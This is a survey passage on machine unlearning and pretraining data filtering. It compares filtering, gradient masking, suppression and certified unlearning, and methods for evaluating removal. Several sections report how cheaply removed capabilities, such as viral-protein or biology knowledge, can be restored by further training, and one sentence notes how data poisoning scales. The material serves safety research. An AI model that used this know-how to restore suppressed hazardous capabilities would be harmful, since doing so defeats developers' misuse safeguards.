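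Models that lacked the knowledge were not harder to control, though some earlier work on toxic text had led people to fear they would be. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer others. The placeholder model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

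### Missed and mistaken labels

Every filter makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford measured their cost by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. If a classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, then

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The classifier disagreed with the labels treated as correct 11 per cent of the time. Flipping one label in ten raises this error rate to about 19 per cent. Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, although further increases mattered less once the error was high.

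A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. This removes nearly all of the target text and a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In experiments that removed up to half of all tokens, aggressive filtering improved the balance between losing the target capability and keeping harmless ones as models grew. It also made every model somewhat worse at everything.

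Rathi and Radford also wanted to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine, but they trained the classifier to find tokens about medicine. The two sets overlap, but some text that improves a model's medical ability may look unrelated to medicine, and more accurate labelling would not catch it.

Missed text may be the more worrying kind of filtering error. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They had made the Spanish versions by translation, so they knew which stories were in Spanish and could train a real reference model, which they call an oracle, on perfectly filtered data. When they let a little of the Spanish through the filter, the model's ability in Spanish rose quickly.

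Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps the Spanish in the training data and tries to confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the network. In each layer they set aside 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units. Training then treats text in three ways:

1. Text labelled as Spanish changes only the reserved part.
2. Text confidently labelled as English passes through the network with the reserved part switched off.
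3. Unlabelled text passes through the whole network and can change all of it.

The last step is to set the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network could still learn Spanish from unlabelled Spanish stories, but these stories mostly change the reserved weights, probably because those weights already handle Spanish best.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by asking how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to match the Spanish of a model trained with masking. When the labels missed 20 per cent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the masked model did as well as an ordinary one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore about 0.7 per cent, whereas for a filter it is 100 per cent by definition. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, masking came close to the perfectly filtered model on Spanish, with a small loss in English.

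They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, which has no perfect labels. One filter removed articles classified as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, at any given level of performance on other subjects. Masking also slowed learning of the other subjects by about 5 per cent. In a relearning test, the masked model and the strictly filtered one each took 350 steps to reach the unfiltered model's level, compared with 325 for the weaker filter and 50 for a model unlearned with RMU.

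The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret than the Spanish one. Both filtered models were trained on some biology in articles on other subjects, so neither was a reference for a model trained without biology, and the result doesn't show whether masking undershot or overshot the right target. The models were also small, and the tests measured only how well they predicted text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops a similar approach with a separate removable module for each labelled capability.

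It is also unclear whether labelling errors will matter more or less in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents work like poisoned ones, a larger training set needs a more accurate filter to keep the number of missed documents from rising.

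### Harder to teach than a filtered model

So far the filtered model has served as the best available result, and other methods have been judged by how close they come to it. That makes sense for data deletion, since a model can't be freer of F than one that never trained on it. For hazardous capabilities, a model that merely lacks the knowledge may not be the best possible result.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as a stand-in. They ranked web documents by medical content, removed the top ones until these made up 20 per cent of the tokens, and pretrained on the rest. Every 50 steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Finally, they trained each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table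 gives the results in millions of tokens:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 |

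At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as much further training as the filtered one. Suppression had fairly small side effects, leaving the model slightly worse than the filtered one at general text and biology questions. Gradient ascent wrecks many models when applied after training, as earlier sections described. Here, ordinary training continued between the ascent steps and may have repaired the damage to other subjects.

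The ratio is more informative than the amounts, since even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of what the largest model trained on. The target was also the unfiltered model's performance before it had seen any of the additional medical papers. Part of what the other models learned in their first 100,000 tokens may have been the style of scientific writing, which would make the filtered model look easier to restore than it was. Siddiqui and colleagues' rule of giving both models the same further training would avoid this problem. Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions. On these, the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one to the end, but token filtering caught up with it.

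Each model had only one pretraining seed, and the largest used a gentler suppression setting than the others. An advantage that appears at four sizes and grows with model size is unlikely to be due to the seed, but medical knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model is still very different from a dangerous capability in a frontier model. *Deep Ignorance* gives some support at a larger scale, since adding circuit breaking to its filtered models made them more resistant to several attacks than filtering alone did.

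The suppressed model fails the standard of retrain equivalence. It does much worse on medical questions than the filtered model and learns medicine more slowly, so it differs from the reference in both outputs and relearning. F also influenced it, because the training used documents from F to push the model away from them. Yet a developer worried about misuse would prefer it. Yoon and colleagues write that forgetting can survive later processing of a model only if the model is indistinguishable from the reference. These results are evidence against that, since the model that resisted relearning longest was easy to distinguish from the reference.

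For hazards, a one-sided requirement fits better:

effort to restore the capability in the altered model ≥ effort to teach it to the reference

An unlearned model that matches the reference's outputs can fail this requirement, as the copy of the model that never learned Korean did, and a suppressed model can more than meet it. The requirement still relies on the reference's resistance as a measure of ignorance, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the gap between *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered and unfiltered models reflects missing information.

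### A threshold or a reference

Even a one-sided comparison with the reference may be too lenient. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without proteins from viruses. These models did worse than models trained on unfiltered data at tasks involving viral proteins, by a margin that grew with model size, and about as well at other tasks. They met the standard of retrain equivalence perfectly, since they had never trained on the removed data, but restoring the largest model's lost performance cost about $80.

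Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could also undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. It suggests that data could be the real obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. But nobody knows how good the data would have to be, and Casper and colleagues doubt whether anyone can yet say that tamper resistance creates a meaningful barrier to misuse.

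A large increase in cost, measured as a ratio, can still be a small amount of money. If suppression during pretraining multiplied a cost of 100 dollars by 20, which no one has shown for models of this size, the result would be 2,000 dollars. That would be a big improvement on the reference, but an organised group could easily afford it.

AI companies' statements about dangerous capabilities refer to absolute levels of risk, which closeness to a reference model does not measure. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it scores no more than 30 on a test of hazardous skill. If the reference model scores 45 because it learned much of the skill from harmless data, an unlearned model that scores 44 is very close to the reference but fails the test. If the reference scores 10, an unlearned model that scores 28 passes despite being 18 points above it.

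A reference would still be useful in both cases. In the first, it shows that removing those documents can't be enough, however good the unlearning method is, so the developer needs a larger forget set or a different kind of safeguard. In the second, the 18-point gap is a reason to check whether more of the skill is hidden in the weights, and the reference gives a baseline for how fast the skill should come back. The reference is a diagnostic tool in both cases, while the decision to release the model depends on the threshold.

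It is very hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. No one knows, for example, which WMDP score corresponds to significant help for a novice. Comparing a model with a reference avoids this problem, because the distance between two models on the same questions is easy to compute. But the published comparisons with filtered language models all use stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, such as medicine, Spanish or textbook virology, in models too weak to be dangerous. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several frontier developers had said by 2025 that they filtered harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the effect.

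A risk threshold must also account for how people will use the model. A filtered model might be acceptable behind a company's interface, where classifiers can check what users ask and the company controls any search tool. It could fail the same threshold once its weights are public and anyone can train it further, even though its distance from the reference would be the same.

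## What do certified definitions guarantee?

The comparisons described so far require a trained reference model, and they show only how two models differ on the tests someone chose to run. Certified unlearning uses the same standard, a model trained without F, but researchers don't need to train that model. They prove a limit on how well any test could distinguish it from the unlearned one.

The limit takes the (ε, δ) form that the NeurIPS competition tried to estimate from experiments. For every set S of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model is in S is at most e^ε times the probability that the reference model is in S, plus δ. The same holds with the two models swapped.

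### What ε and δ mean

Suppose S contains all the models that pass some test on the forgotten material, and 1 per cent of reference models pass it. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, e^ε is about 1.105, so at most about 1.1 per cent of unlearned models can pass. If ε is 5, e^ε is about 148, so the upper bound is 148 per cent and doesn't restrict how many unlearned models can pass.

The parameters also limit what an investigator can learn. Suppose an investigator receives a single model that is equally likely to come from unlearning or from retraining. However closely they examine it, they can be at most 52.5 per cent sure that it came from unlearning if ε = 0.1, but up to 99.3 per cent sure if ε = 5. δ is a small allowance for cases where these limits fail, and researchers typically set it to 0.0001 or 0.00001 in experiments.

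S can be any set of models, including the set of models that relearn the forgotten material quickly, as the copy of the model with no Korean did. If reference models rarely relearn that fast, a certificate with a small ε rules out fast relearning in the unlearned model, which no comparison of outputs can do.

A certificate also depends on the choice of reference. The definition in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that some procedure without access to F would produce similar models. In the paper, this procedure is mostly training on R and then applying the unlearning method with nothing to forget. A method that set every weight to zero would satisfy the definition with ε and δ both 0, because it would produce the same all-zero model from a retrained one. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still works.

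### How to obtain a certificate

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method that applies to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results.

Getting close to the retrained weights isn't enough for a certificate. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model in which each feature appears in only one training example. Retraining without that example leaves the feature's weight at exactly zero. If an unlearning method leaves it at 0.001, the model is almost identical to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there. Their method therefore moves the weights close to the retrained ones and uses noise to hide the remaining difference:

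1. During training, add a random term b · w to the loss, where w is the list of weights and b is a list of random numbers with standard deviation σ.
2. When someone asks for a deletion, take one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where its new minimum lies.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the slope that remains after the step.
4. Add this bound to a running total, and retrain from scratch if the total exceeds a fixed budget.

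The Newton step is

new w = w + H⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the slope at the current weights, and H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples. For example, a model with one weight might estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the squared error. The original weight is 4. The deleted number 10 contributes a slope of 4 − 10 = −6, and each of the three remaining numbers contributes a curvature of 1. The new weight is 4 − 6/3 = 2, exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

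The step is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step slightly misses the new minimum. At the minimum the slope would be zero, so the remaining slope, called the gradient residual, measures the miss. For logistic regression on n examples with suitably scaled inputs, Guo and colleagues prove that

gradient residual ≤ 1 / (λ²(n − 1))

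where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. They also derive a bound from the actual data, which is several orders of magnitude tighter in practice.

The noise works because weights that leave a residual u when the random term is b would be the exact minimum if the random term had been b − u. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether the developer drew b and missed slightly, or drew b − u and retrained exactly. If σ is large compared with u, the two draws are about equally likely. The budget for the total residual is

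σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

With σ = 10 and δ = 0.0001, this is about 2.3 for ε = 1 and 0.23 for ε = 0.1. A stricter certificate therefore allows fewer deletions before retraining, unless the developer adds more noise.

Noise and a stronger penalty both reduce accuracy. On a dataset of a million scene photographs, supporting more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. But the certificate covers only the linear classifier, which used features from a large network already trained on a billion Instagram pictures. If a deleted photograph had also been among those pictures, its influence on the features would have remained.

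The method also becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that, in models with many weights, removing even one example with a single Newton step can require so much noise that it damages the rest of the model. Using two steps requires far less noise.

### How much can a model forget?

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines deletion capacity as the number of examples a model can unlearn before it does noticeably worse on new data. The paper compares its unlearning method with differential privacy, which adds enough noise in advance to limit how much any example can affect the model. A differentially private model needs no unlearning step, but the noise has to hide every possible deletion.

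With n training examples and d weights, and leaving out constants and the effects of ε and δ, the capacities are

differential privacy: n / d^(1/2)

Sekhari and colleagues' method: n / d^(1/4)

For a million examples and 10,000 weights, this allows roughly 10,000 deletions with differential privacy and 100,000 with the newer method. The newer method does better because it uses the deleted examples to take a Newton step and needs noise only to mask the remaining error. When m of the n examples are deleted, this error scales with (m/n)², whereas the noise for differential privacy scales with m/n, which is larger. The proof assumes a convex loss, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

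The method needs the curvature matrix but not the original training data. For a model with d weights, this matrix has d² entries. A model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries, or about 4 million terabytes at four bytes each.

Some stored information may be unavoidable. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. They point out that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, a model that reports the median gives 5 for both {4, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 100}. After the 4 is deleted, the medians are 5.5 and 52.5, and a method given only the 5 and the 4 can't determine which is correct. Yu and colleagues' results on training order were another case where the model and the forget set didn't contain enough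 information.

Deletion can also make a model less accurate, even when the unlearning is perfect. Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 500 of which were heads. If 200 people who tossed heads withdraw their data, a retrained model estimates the chance at 37.5 per cent. An unlearned model that gives the same estimate meets the certified definition, but it is less accurate than the original. Sekhari and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that, for some problems, no certified method can delete more than a certain share of the data and still guarantee good accuracy.

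### Exact deletion by sharding

Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training retrains only the part of the model that used the deleted data, which achieves ε = δ = 0 without adding noise. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the deleted example was added.

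If K requests arrive together and fall at random among S shards, the expected share of the data in shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Deletion requests | Data in affected shards (S = 20) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard. More shards would help, but each model would then train on less data. With 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of photographs with the correct label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, and handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining.

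Sharding could handle a large forget set if the developer knew in advance what it might have to delete. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, and a developer could likewise put all its virology papers in one shard. This requires finding the papers before training, which is the same problem as in data filtering.

The guarantee is also conditional. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes the guarantee as exact when deletion requests are non-adaptive, meaning people don't choose what to delete in response to the published model. The relatives who withdrew their records after a model revealed a patient's hereditary disease would break this condition.

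### Certificates for neural networks

The proof for linear classifiers relies on the loss having a single minimum, which both the original training and retraining find. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the original model and the reference model may be far apart. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an adaptation that adds a constant to the curvature so that a Newton step is at least well defined. According to Koloskova and colleagues, earlier certificates for neural networks all assume a smooth loss, and most require knowing exactly how smooth it is, which is practical only for simple models.

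Their own approach makes no assumption about the loss. The simplest version shrinks the weights until their overall length, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most C. The original and the reference can then be at most 2C apart, and the developer adds enough noise to hide a difference of that size. The standard formula for the noise in each weight is

σ = C × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

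With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7C. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 1,370C, more than a thousand times the length of the weight vector.

Koloskova and colleagues reduce the noise needed at any one time by spreading it over many steps of fine-tuning on the retain set R. Each step limits the size of the gradient, updates the weights and adds noise. When two models with different starting weights go through this process, the noise gradually masks the difference between them. Once the certificate holds, ordinary fine-tuning on R can restore the model's performance, because this brings back nothing specific to F.

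The tests used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, with a random tenth of the data as the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero, but fine-tuning brought it back to 50 per cent in 23 passes over the data, compared with 30 for retraining. In another test, a network pretrained on public pictures was kept fixed and only its new final layers were unlearned. Reaching 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 then took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

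Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, found worse results with a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and didn't recover after 300 further steps of fine-tuning. They also explain why a certificate of this kind struggles to beat retraining. It has to hold for any starting weights, including random ones, and this implies that

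Pr[bad result from random weights] ≤ e^ε × Pr[bad result from the trained model] + 2δ

If ε is 1 and the short procedure gives a bad result 5 per cent of the time when it starts from the trained model, it can do so at most about 14 per cent of the time when it starts from random weights. It would then usually produce a good model from random weights, so it would itself be a faster way to retrain.

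Dolgova and Stich avoid this by requiring the certificate to hold only for starting points as far apart as the original and the reference usually are. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time. Together, the two changes prevent much of the accuracy loss. But the certificate now depends on an estimate of the distance between the original and the reference. If the true distance is larger than estimated, the certificate may not hold, and checking it directly would require training references again.

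Certificates still seem to reflect a real difference between methods. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, 2026) attacked both certified and uncertified methods. They showed that ε often exceeded 50 for uncertified methods such as gradient ascent, but their attacks gave no reason to doubt the certified ones. However, a certificate describes a procedure, so an outsider still has to check that the developer followed it, as with forging.

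### From one record to a million documents

Differential privacy usually protects one example at a time. As Koloskova and colleagues explain, a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one example becomes, for a group of k examples,

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)

A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one example therefore becomes ε = 100 for a thousand. Since e¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³, an outcome that occurs in one of 10⁴⁰ reference models could occur in every unlearned model without violating the guarantee. The second parameter, δ, makes the guarantee meaningless even sooner. If δ starts at 0.00001, it exceeds 1 at 73 examples, and the guarantee then rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

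To cover a million documents at ε = 0.1, a developer would need a guarantee of ε = 0.0000001 for each document. The noise has to grow at least in proportion to the number of documents covered. In Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, a differentially private model never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy, even with a far weaker target of ε = 50.

Hazardous topics can easily be this large. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8 per cent of the documents in 500 billion tokens of general text. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, it removed about 40 million of them.

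Methods that treat the forget set as a single batch avoid multiplying ε, but the size of the set still matters. In Guo and colleagues' method, the worst-case bound on the residual grows with the square of the batch size, so deleting a thousand examples at once makes the bound about a million times as large as deleting one. Koloskova and colleagues' noise doesn't depend on the size of F because it already allows for any two starting points, but that generality also makes retraining hard to improve on. With sharding, documents scattered at random would affect every shard. None of these methods saves much computation over retraining when the forget set is a whole topic and the model is a large neural network.

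### Changing the counterfactual

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion in terms of everything a company stores and everything other people observe, without comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one. After a deletion, both should look as they would if the person had never sent the company any data. Sekhari and colleagues describe this approach as grounded in cryptography.

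This definition is stricter than retrain equivalence because it also covers the time before the deletion. If a user posts a photograph on a social network and deletes it a week later, her friends have already seen it. They would not have seen it if she had never posted it, so the network violates the definition even if it erases every copy.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, consider this too restrictive and propose "deletion as control". A company may use a person's data freely until she deletes it. Afterwards, the company's stored information must be what it could plausibly have been without her data, assuming everyone else had acted exactly as they did. The network can therefore show the photograph to her friends until she deletes it. After that, it can keep the comments they posted elsewhere after seeing the photograph, but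 it can't keep a hidden copy.

The two definitions treat the patient with the hereditary disease differently. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, the company should never have published a model that revealed her diagnosis. Under deletion as control, her relatives' withdrawals are part of the counterfactual because they happened, even though her record caused them, so the company can meet that definition while the family's absence still hints at her diagnosis.

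Cohen and colleagues show that a company can also satisfy deletion as control by publishing a series of models that is differentially private as a whole, and the accuracy of these models doesn't depend on how many people delete their data. This is possible because the guarantee applies to each person separately. The guarantee gives people more control over their records, but it doesn't limit what a model can do with knowledge it learns from thousands of documents together.

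### What a certificate leaves in place

Polat and colleagues used the deletion floor to derive a limit on certificates based on retraining. A model that stays close to the reference must keep what the reference does well, and better proofs or less noise wouldn't change that. If 90 per cent of reference models can answer questions about a hazard, then at least 89 per cent of unlearned models can answer them too when ε = 0.1 and δ is negligible, and exactly 90 per cent can when ε = 0.

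## Can removal be tested without a reference model?

A certificate applies only to procedures that come with a proof, and most unlearning methods have none. An evaluator who lacks the resources to retrain must judge a model produced by one of those methods using evidence from the model itself or from its training records. Most available tests check for signs that the model trained on the forget set, and only a few check for the knowledge itself.

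### Familiar or new?

To a network retrained without F, the examples in F are new data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, test whether an unlearned network treats them that way. Their hypothesis is that examples used in training leave a shared mark on the weights, which makes the network's activations on those examples statistically dependent. The test has five steps:

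1. Take a sample of the forget set, split it at random into two halves, and record the network's activations for every picture.
2. Pair the pictures in one half with those in the other and compute HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), a measure of dependence that is 0 for independent variables.
3. Reshuffle the pairs and repeat, for 200 scores in all.
4. Do the same for a sample that the network certainly trained on and one that it certainly didn't.
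5. Count the forgotten sample as removed if its scores are distributed more like those of the unseen sample.

For n pairs,

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where K and L contain the similarities between activations within each half, H subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The test requires no labels and no retrained model, only the two samples of known status.

Zhang, Li and colleagues first tried the test on retrained networks, where they knew the right answer. With samples of 1,000 pictures and a tenth of CIFAR-10 removed, it achieved an F1 score of 0.95 (1 is perfect) for ResNet-18 but only 0.66 for a simpler network. They then applied it to unlearned ResNet-18 networks. In retrained networks, it classed 87 per cent of forgotten samples as unseen, compared with 84 per cent after unlearning with random labels and only 3 per cent after a method called Unroll. A standard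 membership inference attack had shown almost no difference between the three.

Passing this test is still weak evidence that an unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one. Networks unlearned with random labels classified 98.6 per cent of the forgotten pictures correctly, compared with 93.3 per cent for the retrained networks. Simply comparing accuracy therefore shows a difference that this test does not detect.

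It is also doubtful that the test measures dependence. The pairs are random, so a picture has no particular connection to its partner. Averaged over every possible shuffle, the formula becomes

average HSIC = Tr(HKH) × Tr(HLH) / (n − 1)³

which depends only on how similar the activations are within each half. A high score means that the network spreads the pictures widely apart. Training on pictures may well have that effect, but a network might also spread out unseen pictures of a subject it knows well. The test is therefore best suited to the small random forget sets it was designed for.

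*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) uses membership inference attacks but corrects for their biases. These attacks can mistake some examples for training data even when the model never trained on them, and Tu and colleagues remove this bias by running a game twice. In the first round, a developer trains a model on R and F and unlearns F. An adversary then tries to distinguish examples in F from those in T, an equally large set that the model never trained on. In the second round, F and T swap places, so the developer trains on R and T and unlearns T.

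Suppose that, on a model trained only on R, the adversary labels 60 per cent of F and 50 per cent of T as forgotten. The difference is +10 points in the first round and −10 in the second, so the average is 0. If imperfect unlearning adds 15 points for whichever set the model was meant to forget, the differences are +25 and +5, and the average is 15. The size of this average is the adversary's advantage, and

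unlearning quality = 1 − advantage of the best adversary

In theory, retraining always scores exactly 1, because the retrained model depends only on R and any bias cancels out. On CIFAR-10, retrained networks scored 0.993 and SSD, the best of six unlearning methods, scored 0.888. Networks that had not unlearned anything scored 0.587, so a score of 0.6 in this experiment is barely better than no unlearning. Tu and colleagues attribute the 0.587 score partly to weak attacks.

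They also connect the score to certificates by proving that

unlearning quality ≥ 4(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1) − 1

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the bound guarantees a quality of at least 0.90. It guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 1.1, so the experiments, which used ε values of 50 and above, couldn't test it closely.

The game doesn't save much computation, because the second round requires another original model, which takes about as much compute to train as a reference. The game also rates an unlearning method, so it can't show whether a particular finished model has forgotten something.

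### Estimating the reference's score

The same set of models can provide references for many forget sets. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models saw each document and the other 300 did not. Each model could therefore serve as a reference for the three quarters of the documents it had not seen.

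Their hypothesis is that a model has memorised a document if it predicts the document well only after training on it. They estimate

mem(x) = mean of M(A(S_i), x) over subsets S_i that contain x
− mean of M(A(S_i), x) over subsets S_i that don't

Here A(S_i) is the model trained on subset S_i, and M is the share of tokens in document x that it predicts correctly from the preceding text. The second mean estimates how well a reference model would do on x. Both means are taken over many models, so differences between training seeds largely cancel out. The ranking of documents was already fairly stable with 96 models.

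A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, while an article that followed a common template for stock-option news scored 0.04. The models could learn the template from other articles, so removing one made little difference. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores. The opposite happens when researchers measure memorisation by how much training text a model reproduces.

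The method takes little compute for 2.1 million separate deletions, since 400 runs, each on a quarter of the data, process as much text as 100 full runs. It works badly for large forget sets. A random quarter of the data has a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, chance of leaving out 20 particular documents, so only one or two of the 400 models would be references for all 20. The subsets also leave out most of a document's near-duplicates, which would remain after an ordinary deletion, so the score can overstate the effect of a deletion.

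Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimate memorisation in one particular model without training any others. They use the order of the training data and copies of the model saved along the way. An early copy has missed all the later training, which Lesci and colleagues correct for with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that uses an untreated group to estimate what would have happened anyway:

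memorisation = (change in score on the trained batch) − (change in score on held-out text)

Each change is the difference in average score between the copy saved just before the model trained on the batch and a later copy. The score is the log probability of a text, so higher is better. For example, the average for a batch might rise from −5,000 to −4,600, while the average for held-out text rises from −5,100 to −4,800. The batch improved by 400 and the held-out text by 300, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 100. Without that training, the later model would have scored about −4,700 on the batch, which a developer could use as a target for unlearning.

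The estimate assumes that the model would have improved equally on the batch and the held-out text if it had trained on neither, and that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a public family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 16,000 text sequences and 96 saved copies. Larger models memorised more and retained it longer. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many earlier batches was no longer detectable, and the most recent batches had the strongest effect. These are averages, so a single document in an early batch could still be well memorised.

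The subtraction causes a problem when the aim is to remove a capability. If training on virology papers makes a model better at virology in general, its predictions of held-out virology papers improve too, and this shared improvement cancels out of the estimate. The estimate of memorisation can therefore be zero even when the model has learned a great deal from the papers. Using general text for comparison would avoid this, but the model's predictions of the two kinds of text might have improved by different amounts even without training on the papers.

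### No linear trace

*LEACE* (2023) defines removal without a counterfactual. A model represents each input as a list of numbers. A concept, such as gender, counts as erased from these representations if no linear predictor can use them to predict it with lower average loss than the best predictor that gives the same output for every input. This must hold for every convex loss, including the standard ones for training classifiers.

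The condition turns out to be simple. It holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every z

where X is the representation and Z the concept. The smallest change that achieves this is

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *LEACE* erases a concept from a whole language model by applying this procedure at each layer in turn. It requires access to the representations and examples labelled with the concept, but no retrained model.

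Passing this test doesn't mean the information is gone. Suppose the representation is a single number, −2 or 2 for one group and −1 or 1 for the other. Both groups average 0, so the concept counts as erased, but squaring the number separates the groups perfectly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the change, so it may not carry over to new examples.

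They also show that a concept erased across a whole dataset can remain detectable within parts of it. Suppose 40 of 50 patients with a collapsed lung have a chest tube, compared with 10 of 50 other patients. Each X-ray is represented by two numbers, a and b, where a is 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 if not, and b is 1 if there is a tube and 0 if not. Erasing the tube leaves only the combination a − 0.6b, which averages 0.2 both for patients with a tube and for those without. But among patients with a collapsed lung, it is 0.4 for those with a tube and 1 for those without.

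He, Li and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable if the two labels are associated and the representation keeps any linear information about the diagnosis. In their experiments on real chest X-rays, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

In another way, the standard is stricter than retrain equivalence. Yong and colleagues' reference networks, which never trained on aeroplanes, would fail the linear test, because features learned from other pictures also help a new last layer identify aeroplanes.

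### Deletions that leave no visible change

A test can also fail because the deletion hardly changes anything the test measures. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 image classifiers on pictures of pets and aircraft. They retrained networks without a given picture, so they knew that the deletion was exact. An evaluator allowed to raise false alarms at most 5 per cent of the time failed to detect many of these deletions.

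For 7.8 per cent of the pictures in one analysis, the evaluator detected the deletion only when it used more of the network's internal activity. It missed the deletion of a cocker spaniel picture, for example, with the 36 dimensions that determine the network's answer, but detected it with 256. Some of these detections may be luck, because each picture had only one retrained network and the researchers tried ten different numbers of dimensions.

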